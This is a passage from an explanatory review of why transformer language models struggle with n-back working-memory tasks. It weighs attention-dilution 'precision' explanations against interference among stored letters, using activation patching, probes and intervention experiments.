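The last column comes from solving the formula for Δ. To give the target a share p of the weight, a head needs a lead of ln(L − 1) + ln(p / (1 − p)), so the lead must grow by about 2.3 for each tenfold increase in length. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) derive the same logarithmic growth for the more realistic case where the irrelevant scores vary at random. They add that a longer text is more likely to contain an irrelevant token that gets a high score by chance.

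A lead of 5 is plausible. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores in each head of two open models, Gemma 2B and 7B, as they processed a program file of about 4,000 tokens. The gap averaged 5.7 in one model and 5.8 in the other. A head with a gap of 5.8 can put at most about 8% of its weight on any one of 4,000 tokens. But some heads had far larger gaps, up to 32.7 in Gemma 7B, and could put nearly all their weight on one token.

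Veličković and colleagues also proved that in a transformer with a finite vocabulary, every head's weights must flatten out if the text becomes long enough. Replacing softmax with a similar function would not necessarily help. Mudarisov, Petrova and colleagues (2025) showed in *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism* that if the scores stay within a fixed range, the same happens with any smooth function that converts scores to weights without taking the text's length into account.

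Dilution does cause failures in very long texts. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to find the document that answers a question. With 500 documents in the input, the model found the right one 95.8% of the time, and that document accounted for 91% of what the attention heads in one late layer passed on. With 10,000 documents, or about a million tokens, it found the right one 0.2% of the time, and the document's share fell to 1%. Multiplying the attention scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of documents raised the success rate to about 17%.

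Even here, dilution is only part of the explanation, because it shrinks the target's weight without changing which position scores highest. At least one head in that layer gave the right document the top score for 98% of questions with 500 documents, but for only 8% with 10,000, so other documents usually scored higher. Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell from 95.0% to 16.2% over the same range, but outside researchers can't inspect its weights to see why.

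An n-back test is much shorter, so with a lead of 5, a target among 24 letters would still get 87% of the weight. The input is also the same 24 letters whether the task is 1-back or 6-back. The precision account can therefore explain why performance falls as n rises only if a head's lead shrinks with n, perhaps because the fifth letter back is harder for a model to distinguish from the sixth than the first is from the second.

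### Evidence for the precision account

In *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, Gong and Zhang trained very small transformers only on the n-back task. Their main model had one layer with one attention head, and lacked the feed-forward network that normally processes each position separately after attention. They trained 50 of these models for each value of n, on 800 sequences of 24 letters.

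Accuracy fell as n rose. During training, the attention weights gradually concentrated on the position n places back, and the models were more accurate when that position had a higher weight. The weights also spread more widely as n rose, which Gong and Zhang suggested might cause the capacity limit.

These are correlations, though. A model that had learned 3-back less well for any reason would probably have both lower accuracy and more widely spread weights. Most versions with two layers or more heads exceeded 95% accuracy at every n tested, declining only slightly. Gong and Zhang warned that their model was too simple to compare directly with large language models.

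### Evidence for interference

Xiong and colleagues found in 2026 that a two-layer transformer could learn to do working memory tasks perfectly, but a varied set of pretrained models, which had learned from ordinary text, could not do them perfectly. When they looked inside the pretrained models, they found that the models encoded several items in overlapping form. To answer correctly, the models had to suppress the irrelevant items rather than simply copy the relevant one from the input.

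The running vector at the current letter may contain a strong trace of the target and weaker traces of its neighbours. If these traces lie along similar directions, later layers can't easily read one without picking up some of the others. When Xiong and colleagues suppressed information about the items' content, performance improved, which suggests that the overlap was causing errors.

The models' bias towards recent items doesn't favour either account, because weight that spills onto neighbouring letters would produce the same bias. It also isn't enough to show that, on average, the weights are highest on the target, since they might still be in the wrong place on the trials the model gets wrong.

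### Fifteen models on the same task

Dongyu Gong, who proposed the precision account with a co-author, tested it against its rival in October 2026. Gong used seven Pythia, four GPT-2 and four Qwen2.5 models, ranging from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Each sequence had 24 letters, including four lures. At each letter, Gong measured how strongly the model preferred "m" (match) to a dash (no match). Gong then converted this preference into an answer using a cut-off chosen on 200 separate sequences, so a general bias against "match" could not lower the scores much.

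The median d′ fell from 2.57 at 1-back to 0.91 at 4-back and 0.52 at 6-back. The largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, scored much higher than the others at 1-back (4.28) but fell to 1.15 at 6-back. At 2-back, the models wrongly answered "match" to a median of 79% of the lures one place from the target, compared with 4% of other non-matches.

Gong then used *activation patching* to find the heads that mattered. The researcher runs the model on two sequences that differ only in the target letter, so the right answer is "match" for one and "no match" for the other. They then copy the output of a single head from the first run into the second. If this shifts the model's output towards the first run's answer, that head carries information the model uses. In most models one head dominated, and at 2-back it alone restored between 16% and 73% of the difference between the two runs.

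### Where the weights fall when the model is wrong

If poor precision caused the missed matches, the important heads should have put their weight in the wrong place on those trials. Gong counted the five most important heads as locating the target if they gave its line of text at least as much weight as the line before or after it. By this measure, they failed to locate it on a median of only 16% of missed matches at 2-back, 7% at 3-back and 8% at 4-back.

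To find where the answer went wrong, Gong trained a simple classifier to read "match" or "no match" from the heads' outputs. On 41–57% of misses, depending on n, the heads had located the target but their outputs already indicated the wrong answer. On another 27–43%, the outputs indicated the right answer but later layers lost it.

The measure is lenient, because a head can pass it while giving most of its weight to lines further away. Qwen2.5-14B is also an exception, since its main heads missed the target on 68% of misses at 2-back and 51% at 3-back. GPT-2 Large had similar figures, but the medians exclude it because its main heads gave no weight to any of the three lines. The Qwen2.5-14B result matters because that model is the most like those in use today. But it may only mean that the five heads are a poor guide to what a larger model does, since replacing the main heads' outputs harmed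 Qwen2.5-14B much less than the small models.

By contrast, on 91–96% of the errors on lures, a neighbouring line, usually the lure's, got more weight than the target, as the precision account predicts. However, Gong found that the heads mostly attend to the current letter wherever it appeared. On a true match, that letter is at the target, so the heads locate the target. When the models correctly answered "no match", the heads located the target only about 25% of the time. On a lure, a head that attends to the current letter will find it at the wrong distance, but the model can still answer correctly if it also uses the distance. So the location of the weights alone can't explain why the model gets lures wrong.

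### What a probe can read

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict a fact from a model's internal activity. If it succeeds on new examples, the activity contains information about that fact. Gong trained probes to tell matches from lures using the running vector at the current letter. In both cases, the current letter has appeared before, so only the distance back to that earlier appearance distinguishes them.

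One can score the probe and the model in the same way, by how often a randomly chosen match gets a higher score than a randomly chosen lure (0.5 is chance). The models' preference for "m" had a median score of 0.63 at 2-back and 0.58 at 3-back. Probes on the best layer scored 1.00 and 0.98. On trials where the model labeled a lure as a match, the probe still correctly identified a median of 95% of the lures at 2-back and 86% at 3-back.

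These models had thus computed the matching letter's position but largely failed to use it. The position was easiest to read in the middle layers and faded towards the output.

Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, found a similar gap in a different task. They gave small open models a prompt that assigned the value "apple" to one key and, after some filler text, "banana" to a second key. After more filler, they asked for the first key's value. Most of the wrong answers were still one of the possible values, so the model had probably identified what kind of answer to give. With 256 tokens of filler, a probe could recover the right value on 74% of the trials where Qwen2.5-3B had chosen the wrong one, compared with about 2% expected by chance. Despite the paper's title, Karim and colleagues explain these errors as a failure to route available information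 to the output.

A probe trained on many labelled examples shows that a researcher can extract information from the model, but not that the model uses the information or could easily do so. A running vector may encode the distance because that helps the model predict text in general, while the part that chooses between "m" and a dash doesn't use it. To find out what affects that choice, researchers have to change something and see whether the choice changes.

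### Sharpening the weights and removing the distractors

Gong made several such changes, or *interventions*, in all 15 models at 2-back, 3-back and 4-back. After leaving out two cases in which the model was already close to guessing, there were 43 combinations of model and n. The median effects were as follows (the figures for flattening and for removing the target's letter cover only 2-back and 3-back):

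| Change inside the model | Change in d′ |
|---|---|
| Replace the outputs of the ten most important heads with their averages | −0.93 |
| Do the same to ten random heads in the same layers | 0.00 |
| Sharpen the weights of the three most important heads | +0.05 |
| Flatten the weights of those heads | −0.32 |
| Halve the letter content of every earlier item except the target | +0.60 |
| Remove content in random directions instead | −0.03 |
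| Remove the target's letter content instead | −1.54 |

To sharpen a head, Gong divided its scores by 0.67 before the softmax, which made every lead about 1.5 times as large. In the example with 100 positions, this would raise Δ from 5 to 7.5 and the target's weight from 0.60 to 0.95. If diluted weights had been the main problem, a change this large should have helped considerably. When Gong changed all the heads in a model at once, slightly flatter weights worked best in 19 of 30 cases and sharper ones in only two.

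To weaken the distractors' content, Gong averaged the running vectors for each of the 20 letters and used the differences between these averages to find the directions that encode letter identity. Halving each distractor's component in these directions blurs its identity without changing its position. This raised d′ in 42 of the 43 cases. False alarms fell from roughly 20–30% to about 10%, while hits hardly changed. In Qwen2.5-14B, d′ at 3-back rose from 1.60 to 3.38, higher than the model's 2-back score without the intervention.

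A simplified formula from Gong shows why the two changes could have such different effects:

d′ = (S + β) / √(σ_D² + σ_Z²)

S is the signal from comparing the current letter with the target. β is the shift that the distractors cause, which is negative if they make non-matches look like matches. σ_D is the random variation from the distractors, and σ_Z is all other random variation. With the invented values S = 2, β = −0.5, σ_D = 1 and σ_Z = 0.5, d′ is 1.34. Halving the distractors' content halves both β and σ_D, which raises d′ to 2.47. Sharpening a few heads removes only the distractor content that those heads let through. If that is 5% of the total, d′ rises only to 1.42.

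The same formula predicts that removing all the distractor content would help even more than removing half. In the real models it helped less, with a median gain of 0.46, and the formula doesn't explain why.

The gain of 0.60 also needs careful interpretation. The experimenter had to tell the program which letter was the target, so the method couldn't be used to improve a model in practice. Blurring every other letter also makes the task much easier, because a clear repetition of the current letter can then only be a match. It would help a model with poor precision too, because weight that spilled onto the neighbouring letters would pick up little misleading information.

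The case for interference therefore depends on sharpening having had so little effect, and sharpening is an imperfect test. It exaggerates the existing differences in a head's attention weights, so a head that gives most weight to a lure will give it even more. A more direct test would be to force the main heads to put their weight on the target. If the models still made most of their errors, the precision account would be very hard to defend. For missed matches, the evidence against that account is already good, because in most of the models the weight was on the target and sharpening should have helped.

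### Why a second layer helps

The precision account fits the one-layer transformers for which Gong and Zhang proposed it better. Gong trained 300 new ones, and their average d′ fell from 2.67 at n = 1 to 2.15 at n = 6. But the cause of this decline seems more complicated than dilution.

A single layer produces a weighted average of what the letters contribute, and an average with fixed weights can't show whether two letters are the same. Suppose that K adds k to the decision and T adds t, and that the current letter has weight a and the target weight b. The four possible pairs then give these totals:

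- K and K: ak + bk
- T and T: at + bt
- K and T: ak + bt
- T and K: at + bk

The two matches' scores add up to the same total as the two non-matches' scores, so no cut-off can put both matches above it and both non-matches below it. The model can detect a match only if the weights change when the letters are the same.

Gong confirmed this by forcing trained one-layer models to divide all their weight between the current letter and the target in a fixed proportion. The models' focus was then perfect, in the sense that no weight went anywhere else, but their d′ dropped to between −0.07 and 0.07, which is no better than guessing.

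The precision account also predicts that a head's preference for the right distance over the neighbouring ones will weaken as n rises. The preference did not weaken steadily. It averaged 4.5 at n = 1, rose to 6.7 at n = 5 and fell to 3.6 at n = 6. Models with a stronger preference were no less likely to respond incorrectly to lures. Replacing softmax with certain other functions made the decline less steep, so the way a model turns scores into weights has some effect. However, a version designed to prevent dilution in long texts did not help.

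With a second layer, the model can first copy the target letter and then compare it with the current one. This avoids the problem and, in models with a suitable position code, eliminates the decline.

The pretrained models have 6 to 48 layers, more than enough for this method, so the transformer design does not make their limit unavoidable. The limit depends on what they learned from ordinary text, which rarely requires comparing each letter with the one exactly four places earlier.

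For comparison, Gong trained an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one letter at a time and can store what it has read only in a fixed-length list of numbers. With 32 numbers, its d′ fell from 8.2 at n = 1 to 1.8 at n = 6, but with 512 it stayed at 7.9 or higher. A shortage of storage should produce this pattern, with performance falling as there is more to hold and improving when storage is added. The transformers' problem is different, because they can reread every letter at each step.

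### Larger and newer models

No one has run a test of this kind on a frontier model. The newest models in Gong's experiment date from 2024, and the largest has 14 billion parameters. Within that range, removing interference helped larger models more, which suggests that size alone does not remove the problem. But the companies that make the most capable models don't publish their parameters, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment on those models.

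Those models may not have the limit that needs explaining, at least in easy versions of the task. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 beat people across 1-back to 3-back, and described the models they tested as near-perfect at repeating digits in reverse.

*Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* reports almost the opposite about reversal. The 15 frontier models tested repeated digits forwards almost perfectly, but their scores fell sharply when they had to reverse them. The two studies may have used different models or lists of different lengths. This paper suggests that interference during manipulation, rather than poor storage, could produce such a limit. That fits the interference account, but the evidence is a pattern of scores, which could have other causes.

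### What this means for the psychological claim

The models' internal activity even records where a repeated letter was, so the claim that they have room for only a few letters now looks very weak. A simple lack of focus doesn't explain the results well either, because the attention weights were usually on the target when the models missed a match, and sharpening those weights barely helped.

Interference of this kind might also explain the errors in *Unable to Forget*, but nobody has yet shown this by looking inside those models. The lists in those tests were also long enough that dilution could have contributed.

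Gong sees a resemblance to theories in which people also still have the relevant items in memory but can't keep other items from competing when they need to use one. The resemblance is real, and more specific than the fact that both people and models do worse as n rises, but it hasn't been proven that the underlying process is the same. Psychologists have inferred interference in people from their answers and response times. They can't halve the letter content of a distractor in someone's memory to see whether the person improves, so "interference" may describe different processes in people and transformers.

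The theory of human memory gives little reason to prefer one account of the models over the other. Gong and Zhang based the precision account on the psychologist Randall Engle's work on executive attention. Gong cites the same work in support of the interference account, which is reasonable because Engle's theory doesn't cover softmax. If a model's attention weights are on the right letter but its answer depends on the wrong letters, it has still failed to select the relevant information, and a psychologist could fairly call that a failure of selective attention.
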